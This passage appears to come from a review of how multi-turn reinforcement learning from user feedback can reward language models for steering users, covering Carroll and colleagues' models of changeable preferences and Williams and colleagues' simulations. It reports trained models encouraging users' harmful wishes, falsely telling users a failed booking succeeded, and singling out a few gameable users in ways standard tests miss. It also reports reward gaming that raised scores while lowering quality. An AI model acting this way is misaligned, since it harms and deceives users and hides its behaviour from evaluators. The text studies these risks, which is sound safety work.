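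Two other results from this setting suggest that whole-conversation credit isn't a reliable improvement. On UltraInteract, crediting later reward on dataset histories gave a win rate of 34.4%, far below the original model's. The version with the highest reward-model score (0.93, against 0.87 for REFUEL) had a win rate more than nine points below REFUEL's. It had also drifted further from the original model, which is a common sign of reward gaming.

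### Simulating ahead before rating a reply

CollabLLM moves the future into the rating itself. For each candidate reply, Wu and colleagues have a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a limited number of turns, score the result, and average over several continuations. They call this average the multiturn-aware reward. The score for a conversation is

task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement.

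Task success measures how closely the final product matches a reference, such as the article the simulated user has in mind. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues then rank the candidates at each turn by this reward, treat the better one as preferred, and apply DPO, which adjusts the model directly on such pairs. (They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.) This step looks like ordinary preference training on single replies, but each reply receives credit for everything inside the simulated window. A developer could accurately describe it as preference training on single replies without telling readers that the ratings took several later turns into account.

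The CollabLLM paper tested its method on Llama-3.1-8B. One comparison was the same model prompted to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The table shows CollabLLM's results with DPO when the model took part in the simulations during training. The measures are similarity to the target article, the share of programs that pass their tests, and the share of correct answers, all out of 100. A language model rated interactivity on the same scale.

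| Task | Measure | Original model | With the prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | Similarity | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Coding | Tests passed | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| | Interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| | Interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Interactivity rose most, but the training reward included a very similar rating, so the increase mainly confirms that training worked as intended. The gains in task success were smaller but more informative, because making the user easier to please does not by itself make the model's text more similar to a hidden article.

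Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write documents with anonymous assistants. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. A model could raise satisfaction by steering users, but it would be harder to save them time that way. Participants' comments suggested that the ordinary models passively agreed with them, while CollabLLM, which was trained with credit for later turns, asked useful questions and offered suggestions.

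Their ablation on document editing is the cleanest test of cross-turn credit among these experiments, because it kept the same conversation-level score and changed only how many turns were simulated before scoring. Simulating one, two or three turns ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than scoring the conversation right after the reply, and longer windows generally helped more. The result comes from one task with a simulated user, but it supports the claim that some useful behaviour brings benefits only in later turns. Because the score ignores anything after the window, it also weakens the incentive for slow steering strategies, but not for those that work by the next turn.

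### Rewards along the way

Some tasks produce rewards during the conversation, so a training method has to divide them among the replies. In UserRL, Qian and colleagues built eight tasks with simulated users, such as working out a traveller's preferences or guessing a hidden rule. Most of the tasks use scoring rules to measure the progress made in each turn.

The model holds eight conversations from each opening. Training takes each reply's signal, subtracts the group's average conversation score, and divides by the spread of the scores. Besides the three signals described earlier, including the raw reward that made training collapse, Qian and colleagues tried one that rescales a reply's own reward from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0.5 to 1. They scored conversations by either a plain sum of rewards or a discounted sum that gives more weight to earlier rewards. The results below are averages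 over all eight tasks for models with 8 and 4 billion parameters.

| Signal for each reply | Conversation score | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every reply | Discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Own and later rewards | Discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Own reward, rescaled | Discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Same score for every reply | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

As Qian and colleagues write the formula, the rescaled signal gives a reply no credit for later rewards, because the group's average is the same for all replies in a group. Yet this version came within 0.03 of the best one for the larger model and within 0.02 for the smaller. For the smaller model, it also beat the scheme that explicitly counts later rewards. The collapse with raw rewards may therefore have come less from missing credit than from how training treated turns with zero reward. A useful question with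 a reward of zero falls below the group's average, so training discourages it. Rescaling raises the zero to 0.5, which softens this penalty but, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, still does not distinguish useful questions from useless ones.

Discounting the conversation score improved both models by about 0.06. A discounted score is higher when a conversation succeeds early, which counters the incentive to prolong it. The trained models also earned their rewards sooner.

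Qian and colleagues included one task, PersuadeGym, in which the model tries to change a simulated user's attitude to a claim, and the reward for each turn directly measures its influence on the user. The 4B model scored 0.579 when its replies got credit for later rewards and 0.464 when every reply received the same score. The 8B model showed no such advantage (0.524 against 0.532), and with only 42 test conversations, the difference for the 4B model could be due to chance.

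Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with people in two of the guessing games. In the game where the model guesses what the user is thinking of, the 4B model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 because people treated the game as cooperative and volunteered hints. Skills learned with a simulated user can therefore carry over to people, at least when the people want the model to succeed.

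### Credit from the user's next message

A single reward at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which reply helped. Methods from 2026 keep the final reward and add feedback on individual turns, often based on how the user reacts. In *EIBench*, the simulated user's final emotional state sets an outcome score between −1 and 1. Training combines this score with a reward for how the user changes at each turn, while testing uses only the outcome score.

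*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) proposes a related method called FACA. The model holds several conversations for each prompt. FACA rewards each conversation as a whole for verified task completion. It also uses each reaction from the simulated user to give extra credit to what the model did since the user's previous message. Because these reactions are already part of the conversation, the method needs neither extra simulations nor a separate model to grade each turn.

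This extra credit covers only the next turn, but that is enough to reward flattery, because a favourable reaction might be relief at a solved problem or pleasure at a compliment. The task reward limits how much a model can gain from compliments that do not help finish the task. Without a checkable task, as in emotional support or open-ended advice, developers would have to rely on a judge or the user's own reaction.

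In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta (2026) convert the user's reaction into written advice. They first trained a simulator on human conversations, including people's own accounts of why they sent their messages and how they felt about the replies. The simulator writes a private thought along with each visible message. They then trained agents on the UserRL tasks, using rewards for the whole conversation. They also added a coach, a language model that reads the simulator's private thought and next message after each reply and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better.

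A copy of the agent then reads the note and estimates how likely each token of the original reply would have been with that advice. Training weights each token by σ(βΔ), where Δ is the token's log-probability with the note minus its log-probability without it, and β sets how sharply the weight responds. The weight is above one half for tokens the note makes more likely and falls toward zero for tokens it makes less likely. The coaching term never directly lowers a token's probability. When the agent is in use, it receives only the visible conversation.

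An agent trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user scored 26.1 on average across nine simulated users not seen in training. Training with the new simulator raised the score to 29.5, and coaching raised it to 31.1, so changing the simulated user helped about twice as much as adding credit from the next reaction. The coaching notes could teach an agent to notice a need that the user never mentioned, but they could just as well teach it what pleases the user. Scores from simulated users cannot fully distinguish these two effects, and a simulator may react differently from a person.

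### Use in deployed assistants

Several of these methods come from companies that build AI products. Google researchers developed MTPO, Microsoft researchers worked on CollabLLM with Stanford and Georgia Tech, and Salesforce developed UserRL. Publication doesn't show that these companies train their products with the methods. Lang and colleagues present MTPO as a proof of concept on small models, and Wu and colleagues used an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

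Phan and colleagues write that simulated users have become common in benchmarks and, increasingly, in the later training of agents. They cite research papers for this rather than accounts of particular products.

As with one-reply training, this evidence does not show how the most widely used assistants are trained. Knowing the algorithm's name would not be enough to tell, since CollabLLM uses DPO, a standard method for single replies. To judge whether training rewards steering, an outsider would need to know what information the rater or reward model had when scoring a reply, especially whether it included anything the user said afterwards.

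## When does it pay to change the user?

When a person changes during a conversation, the way they judge it changes too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this mathematically. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The best policy (the rule for choosing replies that earns the highest total satisfaction on average) is therefore to soothe her and support her eating fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

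### A user whose judgement can change

The usual model behind reinforcement learning has situations, actions, a rule for how actions lead to new situations, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the user judges a reply, including preferences, beliefs and mood. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. For a conversation, it consists of

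- the possible histories h,
- the possible cognitive states θ,
- the possible replies y,
- a rule giving the probability of each next history and next cognitive state, given the current h, θ and y,
- a rating r(h, y; θ) for each reply, which depends on the cognitive state of the person judging it.

A reply can therefore change the user as well as the conversation, and a changed user may rate the same reply differently. Carroll and colleagues define the rating as what a good preference-learning method would recover from the person at that moment. They don't separate real changes in values from the effects of better information or a good mood, because current methods can't do so reliably.

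They define influence by comparison with how the user's cognitive state would develop if the system always took a do-nothing action, which they assume it has. A policy influences the user if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would be under constant inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every best policy for that objective influences the user. The definition also covers side effects, so an objective can create this incentive even if nothing in it refers to the user's state.

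Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the user's mood as part of the history, which would keep a single reward function and avoid the new formalism, still involves choosing which of the user's selves does the judging. The most natural version lets the user's present self judge each moment, which is only one of several possible choices.

### Who judges, and when

If the user's judgement can change, an instruction to maximise the user's ratings is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which version of the user does the rating. Write θ_t for the user's state at turn t, θ_start for their state before the first reply and θ_end for their state after the last. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are

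real-time reward: the sum over turns of r(h_t, y_t; θ_t),

final reward: the sum over turns of r(h_t, y_t; θ_end),

initial reward: the sum over turns of r(h_t, y_t; θ_start).

Their main example is Bob. At each turn the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and would not want to see them even if he came to believe them. The converted Bob rates being shown them at +100. Suppose the natural Bob rates being left alone at 0.

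Under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracies on all T turns gives a reward of −100 on the first turn and 100 on each later turn, for a total of −100 + 100(T − 1). This total is 0 for two turns, so in any longer conversation the best policy converts him and keeps him converted. In an endless conversation with discount factor γ, converting him increases total reward whenever γ is above 0.5.

The three objectives give different totals for the same three turns.

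| Objective | Who judges each turn | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob before the conversation | 0 | −300 |
| Real-time reward | Bob at that turn | 0 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob after the conversation | 0 | 300 |

Final reward constrains the system least, because once Bob's preferences have changed, he approves even of the turn that changed them. Influencing him is therefore rewarded even at a horizon of one turn.

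Carroll and colleagues match each objective to a way of training language models on conversations. For real-time reward, users rate each reply as they go, with a thumbs up or down or a choice between two replies, and training maximises the total. In 2024 they added that this was not known to be common practice. For final reward, users give one rating at the end of the conversation. For initial reward, developers learn what a user wants beforehand, fix that as the reward model, and then train over long simulated conversations.

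A reward model that stays fixed during training can give real-time reward instead of initial reward, depending on the state people were in when they rated the responses. Suppose developers collect turn-by-turn ratings from thousands of users and fit one model to them. If the history shows how a user feels, the model can learn that cheerful users give 0.9 to a response that deflated users would give 0.5, and the frozen model then reproduces real-time reward.

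This argument assumes that the history reveals the user's cognitive state, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers enough different states. Without these assumptions, the reward model mixes the preferences of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to influence the user to remain even then, since an accidental mixture is unlikely to balance a person's different selves correctly.

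If a system is judged by the user's initial preferences, it can't increase its reward by changing those preferences, but it may have an incentive to preserve them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the optimal policy under this objective is to keep him one and draw him back if he loses interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because a user who is locked in may repeat the same preference.

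Training on initial reward can also move a user away from their starting state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. The best policy by the ambitious Derek's preferences keeps encouraging him to write poetry, even though he rates every later turn at −10. Judging every turn by the original user's preferences removes the reward for changing the judge's mind, but the system may still change the user to achieve something the original user wanted.

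Ordinary one-reply training fits two of Carroll and colleagues' descriptions, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is a reply, the objective is myopic. If a step is a token, the objective resembles final reward, because the rater judges the whole reply after being influenced by reading it. Training that is myopic across replies can therefore still reward a reply for flattering its reader, as described earlier.

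### When the rater is not the user

In much preference training, the rater is a third party that reads a conversation without taking part in it, such as a paid annotator or a language model. Carroll and colleagues observe that the direct incentive is then to influence the rater, not the user.

In the first section's example, the student gave the ratings. Discouraging them from checking their work earned 9 points, while encouraging it earned 7, because a student who didn't check missed the error in the second answer. Suppose an expert annotator gives the ratings instead, and agrees with the student about the first reply. The annotator sees the error whether or not the student checks, and rates the second answer 2. Encouraging the student to check now earns 5 + 2 = 7 points and discouraging them earns 4 + 2 = 6, so there is no longer an incentive to discourage checking.

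The incentive to influence the student returns if the annotator doesn't know the subject and judges the answers by how the student reacts. A student who has stopped checking thanks the assistant, the annotator takes this as a sign of a good answer, and the totals go back to 9 and 7. Carroll and colleagues mention that incentives to influence an annotator may lead to incentives to influence the person in the conversation, but leave the question for future work.

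An annotator who scores a finished conversation is in much the same position as Bob under final reward, because they read the whole conversation before judging it, and the assistant wrote about half of it. Flattering the user may do little to an annotator who isn't the one being flattered, but a confident tone or a missing caveat can sway both. Carroll and colleagues list flattery, authoritativeness and hiding information among the ways training could lead a model to win over its raters. But the annotator can start each conversation afresh, so the assistant can't build their trust over weeks as it might with a regular user.

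Most of the whole-conversation methods described in the previous section train with a simulated user and take the final verdict from a separate judge. If the judge checks whether code passes its tests, making the user content does little to raise the score. MTPO's judge has instructions that mention students feeling comfortable, so the student's mood affects the score directly. Methods that reward the simulated user's next reaction are closer to real-time reward, because the user is again the direct target.

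### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result about Bob for real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 covers simplified settings that meet these conditions:

- There are finitely many situations, and nothing happens by chance.
- The user has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one.
- Only one particular action, taken in a situation that the system can reach, moves the user to the new state.
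- Once changed, the user cannot go back.

When the horizon is long enough, all the best policies change the user if some policy earns a higher long-run average rating per turn once the user has changed than any policy can earn without changing the user. Any fixed margin is enough, however small.

The proof rests on comparing a fixed cost with a growing benefit. Reaching the point where the system can change the user takes a limited number of turns, so it can lose only a limited amount of reward. The gain afterwards accumulates with every turn and eventually exceeds any fixed loss. (Bob strictly falls outside the theorem, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies.)

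Rating scales keep the one-time loss from changing the user small. On a scale from 0 to 1, a user who hates one manipulative reply can take at most 1 point off the total. If the reply leaves them rating every later reply 0.1 higher, the system recovers the loss after ten more turns. The user cannot use the scale to say that a lasting change to them is worse than a single bad turn.

The theorem weights all turns equally, whereas many training methods discount later turns. Discounting removes the incentive for some weak influences on the user that would eventually be worthwhile under the theorem. But as the business plan example showed, very small effects on later ratings can still be worthwhile with a discount factor of 0.95.

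The theorem does not distinguish harmful influence from teaching. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise while she is tired, but once energised she is glad it did and wants more nudges, even when she is tired again. Bob's example has the same structure, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which influence is acceptable. A developer who shortens the horizon to protect Bob also gives up some of the help that Diana would later value.

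### When looking further ahead removes the incentive

Longer horizons can also work against manipulation. Clickbait gets a higher immediate reward than ordinary news, but users become disillusioned and engage less afterwards. Rewarding a recommender for later engagement as well as the next click therefore favors news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

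A chat assistant can face the same trade-off. Suppose it oversells an easy repair and gets a rating of 0.8, while an honest answer would get 0.6. The repair fails, and the user becomes distrustful and rates every later reply 0.4 instead of 0.6. Over one turn, overselling scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. Over two turns both total 1.2, and over three turns honesty scores higher, 1.8 to 1.6. Here the myopic objective encourages manipulation, and crediting the first reply with later ratings discourages it.

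This benefit depends on the harm lowering the user's ratings within the turns that training counts. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, criticises single-session ratings for favouring agreement and immediate comfort over longer-term outcomes. It cites a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat took over a user's life for days, while the user's sleep, eating and grip on reality deteriorated. The case is a good argument for measuring outcomes over a longer period, but a weaker one for adding up more of the same ratings, because a user absorbed in such a conversation may rate every reply highly until the end, and the sum would then reward the assistant for prolonging the harm.

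Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influencing the user earns more than leaving them alone at intermediate horizons, but not at shorter or longer ones. At the start, the system commits to one of the two options. Leaving the user alone earns 1 point per turn. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two turns, because the user dislikes both attempts and only the second changes their judgement. The changed user then gives 9 points, 8 points, 7 points and so on, until the ratings become negative.

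| Turns counted | Leave the user alone | Influence the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 |
| 3 | 3 | −11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

For a horizon of T turns, with T > 2, the total from influence is −½T² + 11½T − 41. This total exceeds T for horizons of 6 to 15 turns. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 turns and found no incentive at either could wrongly conclude that 10 was safe.

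Carroll and colleagues expect patterns with many reversals to be rare in practice, though they construct one in which influence is worthwhile at every odd horizon and no even one. A more realistic problem is that a system can influence people in several ways, each worthwhile at different horizons. Their hypothetical recommender stops using clickbait as its horizon grows, but then learns to make users addicted, which takes longer. Some influence is also impossible at short horizons because it takes several steps.

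"Horizon" can mean the length of the whole conversation, as in the calculations above, or how far ahead the system looks from each turn of a longer one, as when CollabLLM simulated up to three more turns before rating a reply. If the conversation has a fixed length, the best policy in the clickbait example shows news until the last turn and then clickbait, because there are no later ratings for the clickbait to lower. A system that always looks at least one turn further ahead never reaches such an ending in training, so it shows news throughout. Chat training with a known last turn could reward a similar lapse on that turn, such as an overconfident answer.

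### Influence compared with what?

These results rely on a comparison with doing nothing, which is hard to define for an assistant that has to reply. It could refuse, stay vague or give a standard answer, and each would leave the user in a different state. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the do-nothing option and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They still think the comparison is useful for theory, and argue that developers should be more cautious in settings where it is especially hard to define.

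Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the model and make this difficulty clearer. They argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, including when they are asked about them. Psychologists have found that people answer differently depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If preferences are constructed this way, asking users to rate each reply already influences them, and any assistant that collects feedback departs from doing nothing.

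Kanwal and Tran also replace the single cognitive state with layers for short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and broad values. This suggests why real-time ratings can go wrong even when they are sincere. A thumbs up after a soothing reply may reflect Alice's wish for relief, while the request it overrides came from a longer-term goal. The layers make the conflict easier to describe, but someone still has to decide which layer should take priority.

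*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats rewards for actions that go against users' true preferences as a failure of alignment. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this standard can be applied in practice. They argue that even if a person has a single set of true preferences, recovering them would require either a perfect account of human biases or a person who answers without any. If true preferences exist and can be recovered, the developer in the Bob example can train on Bob's. Otherwise, the developer has to choose between Bob's selves.

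A defender of real-time reward can also object that converting Bob is right if converted Bob's +100 is as real as natural Bob's −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes ratings from different selves can be added on one scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting natural Bob give more negative ratings when more turns are at stake doesn't help, because converted Bob could respond with higher ratings, and the two would keep escalating without limit.

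In their best example against adding up ratings, the user's original and new selves both prefer being left alone, by 5 points. The original self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the new self rates them at 25 and 20. Over three turns, leaving the user alone throughout earns 15. Influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so real-time reward favours an influence that neither self wants.

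This is the simplest form of the business plan example, since the user's new state adds 20 points to every rating, as a good mood might. Comparing two replies to the same history would again reveal the 5-point preference but not the 20-point increase. Absolute ratings, such as stars, do include the increase, so training on their sum rewards the model for making the rater more generous as if it had served them better.

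### Users who look ahead

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the user reacts to the system but doesn't plan. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who plan. Each user has a deliberate side that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive side that determines how long they engage. The algorithm tries to maximise engagement over a session and adapts to the engagement pattern it observes. Users know this and can skip an item they would enjoy to influence what they see next.

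Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and a more rewarding one for five. If the user accepts both every time, the algorithm does better by offering the tempting one. For the rewarding item to serve the algorithm at least as well, the user has to turn the tempting item down at least half the time, giving up some enjoyment now. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Users who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, can greatly reduce the foresight required.

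Shirali's examples include a therapy chatbot whose emotionally validating replies prolong conversations but delay progress. A patient who understood how the system learned could disengage from those replies, but someone in distress may struggle to plan several turns ahead. Shirali also assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session, whereas Carroll and colleagues let the system change them. Neither model covers a system that shortens a user's planning horizon, say by making the next reply feel urgent, though this would weaken the defence Shirali describes.

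### Would training find the best policy?

An influence incentive concerns the best policy for an objective, but training may never reach that policy. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this objection to a common way of reasoning about reinforcement learning. Reward reinforces whatever thinking came before it, so a system that has never considered a plan gets no reinforcement for it. Theorems guaranteeing that training converges to the best policy hold only under particular conditions. If they always held, the essay argues, a person's own learning process could force that person to become a drug addict.

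The objection is strong in Bob's case. Suppose an untrained model shows him conspiracies on 10% of turns, whatever state he is in, and that converted Bob rates a turn without them at 0. Showing conspiracies to natural Bob lowers his rating by 100 now. At the next turn, his average rating becomes 0.1 × 100 = +10 instead of 0.1 × (−100) = −10, a gain of only 20. His average rating at the turn after that is the same either way, because his state then depends on what the model did in between. The net effect at the start of training is therefore −80, so training with full credit discourages converting him at any horizon, even though converting him is the best policy.

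But the same training also reinforces showing conspiracies to Bob when he already believes in them, since he rewards this immediately. If the model can tell from the history whether he believes in them, it may learn to show them nearly every time he does. Converting him on the first of three turns would then lose 100 in reward and gain about 200 on the later turns, so training would begin to encourage it. Learning to please users who have already changed can thus make it rewarding to change others. Myopic training also teaches the model to please users who have already changed, but it doesn't credit the conversion with the ratings that follow.

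The outcome depends on whether the model learns to indulge converted Bob before it stops showing conspiracies to natural Bob. If it stops first, it will have no conversions left to reinforce. If converted users keep appearing in training for other reasons, for example because some already believe when they arrive, the model can keep learning to please them. It then needs only an occasional conversion to discover the benefit of converting users. Gao and colleagues' guarantee for REFUEL similarly covers only strategies that the model already produces often enough.

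## Have models trained on user feedback learned to steer?

In simulations, models trained on user feedback have quickly learned to manipulate users for better ratings. It is less clear how much of this was steering, because most of the manipulation also raised the rating of the reply that contained it. The most direct evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Micah Carroll also led the theoretical work on changeable users described in the previous section, and these experiments test whether ordinary training produces the kind of behaviour that work identified as a risk.

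### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot companies get free feedback when users click thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams and colleagues simulated a company that trains directly on these clicks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk with simulated users. After each reply, another language model took the user's point of view and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings for each conversation, then treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. A typical round had 160 conversations per environment, which gave ten thumbs up and ten thumbs down.

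They then trained the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single examples labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of replies. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings levelled off.

As in the scheme described earlier, every reply in a selected conversation received the same label, so a first reply could count as a good example because the user liked the second. Each conversation also started from a different opening message, and some simulated users are easier to please than others. These differences make the labels noisier but don't reward any particular way of replying, because the model doesn't control the opening.

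### What the models learned

Williams and colleagues built four environments with 28 variations, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations.

In therapy-talk, the user describes a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants the chatbot's support for giving in, which the trained model provided. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medication from work, the model called the plan clever and advised watching the inventory so that nobody would notice. In political-questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

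In the booking-assistance task, the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails with an error the user can't see. If the model mentions the error, it tends to get a poor rating. The trained model claimed that the booking had gone through, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

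In the action-advice simulation, the user isn't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or online gambling. GPT-4o-mini reads the chatbot's reply and estimates the probability that the user goes ahead, and the simulation samples the user's decision from that estimate. The user then reports what happened. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action.

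These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model had almost never shown them, except sometimes in action-advice. The method discovers new behaviour only through random variation in the replies, yet small changes to harmless replies were enough to lead the model to manipulation. This bears on the objection that training may never reach the best policy because it can't reinforce what a model never tries. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. A different algorithm, which only imitates the best conversations, gave similar results but worked more slowly and less reliably.

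The simulation's instructions were partly responsible for this behaviour, though. In therapy-talk, the rater's instructions specified what kind of encouragement the user wanted. In booking-assistance, they stated that the user doesn't like errors, and the assistant's instructions stated that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. Williams and colleagues concede that some of this is unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and they don't estimate how common it would be.

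### Finding the 2% who can be manipulated

Because most people would not approve of a therapist encouraging an addiction, Williams and colleagues also trained on mixed groups of users in therapy-talk. Some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval, while the rest rated honest advice more highly. The model could see notes from earlier sessions, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else.

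In a variation where gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to tell them apart by favourite colour, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes on gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

Such narrow targeting makes the harm difficult to detect, because a test that doesn't include the cue can't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed even when every training user had been gameable, and when only 2% had been, they were no different from the original model's.

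This also explains why users' ratings carry a risk that paid annotators' ratings mostly don't. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When a user does the rating, the conversation and any stored notes give the model information about that person, so it can learn to choose tricks that suit them.

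Williams and colleagues also gave a model trained with 10% gameable users a private space to reason before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. For one simulated user addicted to methamphetamine, it reasoned that it needed to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back to therapy. Its training conversations had contained only one reply each, so it had never been rewarded for bringing users back. This is weak evidence of a plan, because the researchers' instructions pushed the model to keep asking why it wanted each goal, and written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives a reply. But it does show that a model can write about long-term influence without having been rewarded for it.

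### Did any of the harm depend on a second turn?

The four environments differ in whether training could credit a reply for anything that happened later.

| Environment | Replies | What earned high ratings | Does it require credit for a later rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Supporting the user's harmful wish | No |
| Political-questions | 1 | Agreeing with the user | No |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | Hiding the failed booking | Not necessarily, since users dislike an error as soon as they read about it |
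| Action-advice | 2 | Replies that led users to act, and so to rate later replies in a better mood | Probably, at least in part |

The targeting of the 2% took place in single-reply conversations, so it games the reward for the current reply, which the reply can earn without changing the user. Williams and colleagues similarly call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to the user, such as a change of values.

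In booking-assistance, a reply that discourages the user from travelling could help the model in both later turns and the current one. A user who decides not to travel won't ask about the ticket again, so the model won't have to hide the error a second time. The reply also avoids mentioning the error now, which improves its own rating.

Action-advice is the clearest case of steering because the reward depends on what the user does between the two replies. As with flattery in the business plan example, a one-sided answer could get a slightly lower rating at first but a higher score for the whole conversation, if the user gambles, has a good evening and rates the next reply generously.

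The simulated users may instead have preferred the one-sided answer from the start. The rater's instructions described them as emotional and as judging replies by how they felt, so a reassuring answer could easily have scored higher immediately. Separating the two effects would require a second run of action-advice in which the model trains on each reply using only that reply's rating, which Williams and colleagues don't report.

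The paper compares one and two turns in an appendix, but for a different purpose. Half the users were gameable, and their opening messages gave little sign of which ones. With one turn, the model struggled to tell the two groups apart, but with two turns it had no trouble. In another run, gameable and other users had identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. About 75% of conversations with gameable users became harmful, compared with 20% with the others.

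A longer conversation therefore helps a model work out whom it can manipulate. This doesn't require credit across turns, because the second reply can use what the user has just said and be reinforced by its own rating. Credit from the later rating could also teach the model to draw the user out in its first reply, but the experiment changed the length of the conversation and how far credit extended across turns together, so it can't separate their effects.

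Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. They expected longer horizons to make manipulation worse, as Carroll's theory suggests, but harmful behaviour did not rise significantly above the level in one- and two-step training. They attribute this to unstable training and conclude that their method doesn't optimise well over many steps. This is plausible because the method gives every reply the same label, so with ten replies, the label on any one mostly reflects the other nine. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory, but it suggests that crude multi-turn training may fail to find slow strategies that the objective rewards.

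The emotional-support experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, varies the credit more directly. But they measured conversation length and benchmark results, not whether the model changed the simulated user in a way that made later rewards easier to earn.

### Counselling over several replies

Baldo and colleagues tested whether reward gaming persists when a model is trained on conversations that include its own earlier replies. When they had trained a clinical counsellor on single replies, its reward score rose while quality fell, and most replies ended up beginning with "Okay". They thought that training on several turns might help, because the reward model would be given the whole conversation and could penalize a recurring habit.

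In the new version, each conversation began from a stored exchange with a patient. The counsellor and a DeepSeek model playing the patient then took turns, for up to four counsellor replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation up to that point. Training then credited every reply in a conversation with the average of its scores, relative to the average for other conversations that began from the same exchange.

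The result resembled that of single-reply training. Scores on MindEval, a benchmark in which a judge rates simulated counselling conversations, rose at first and then fell, while the reward score kept rising. Some of the habits that exploited the reward were also the same, such as asking several questions at once and giving the patient a list of answers to choose from.

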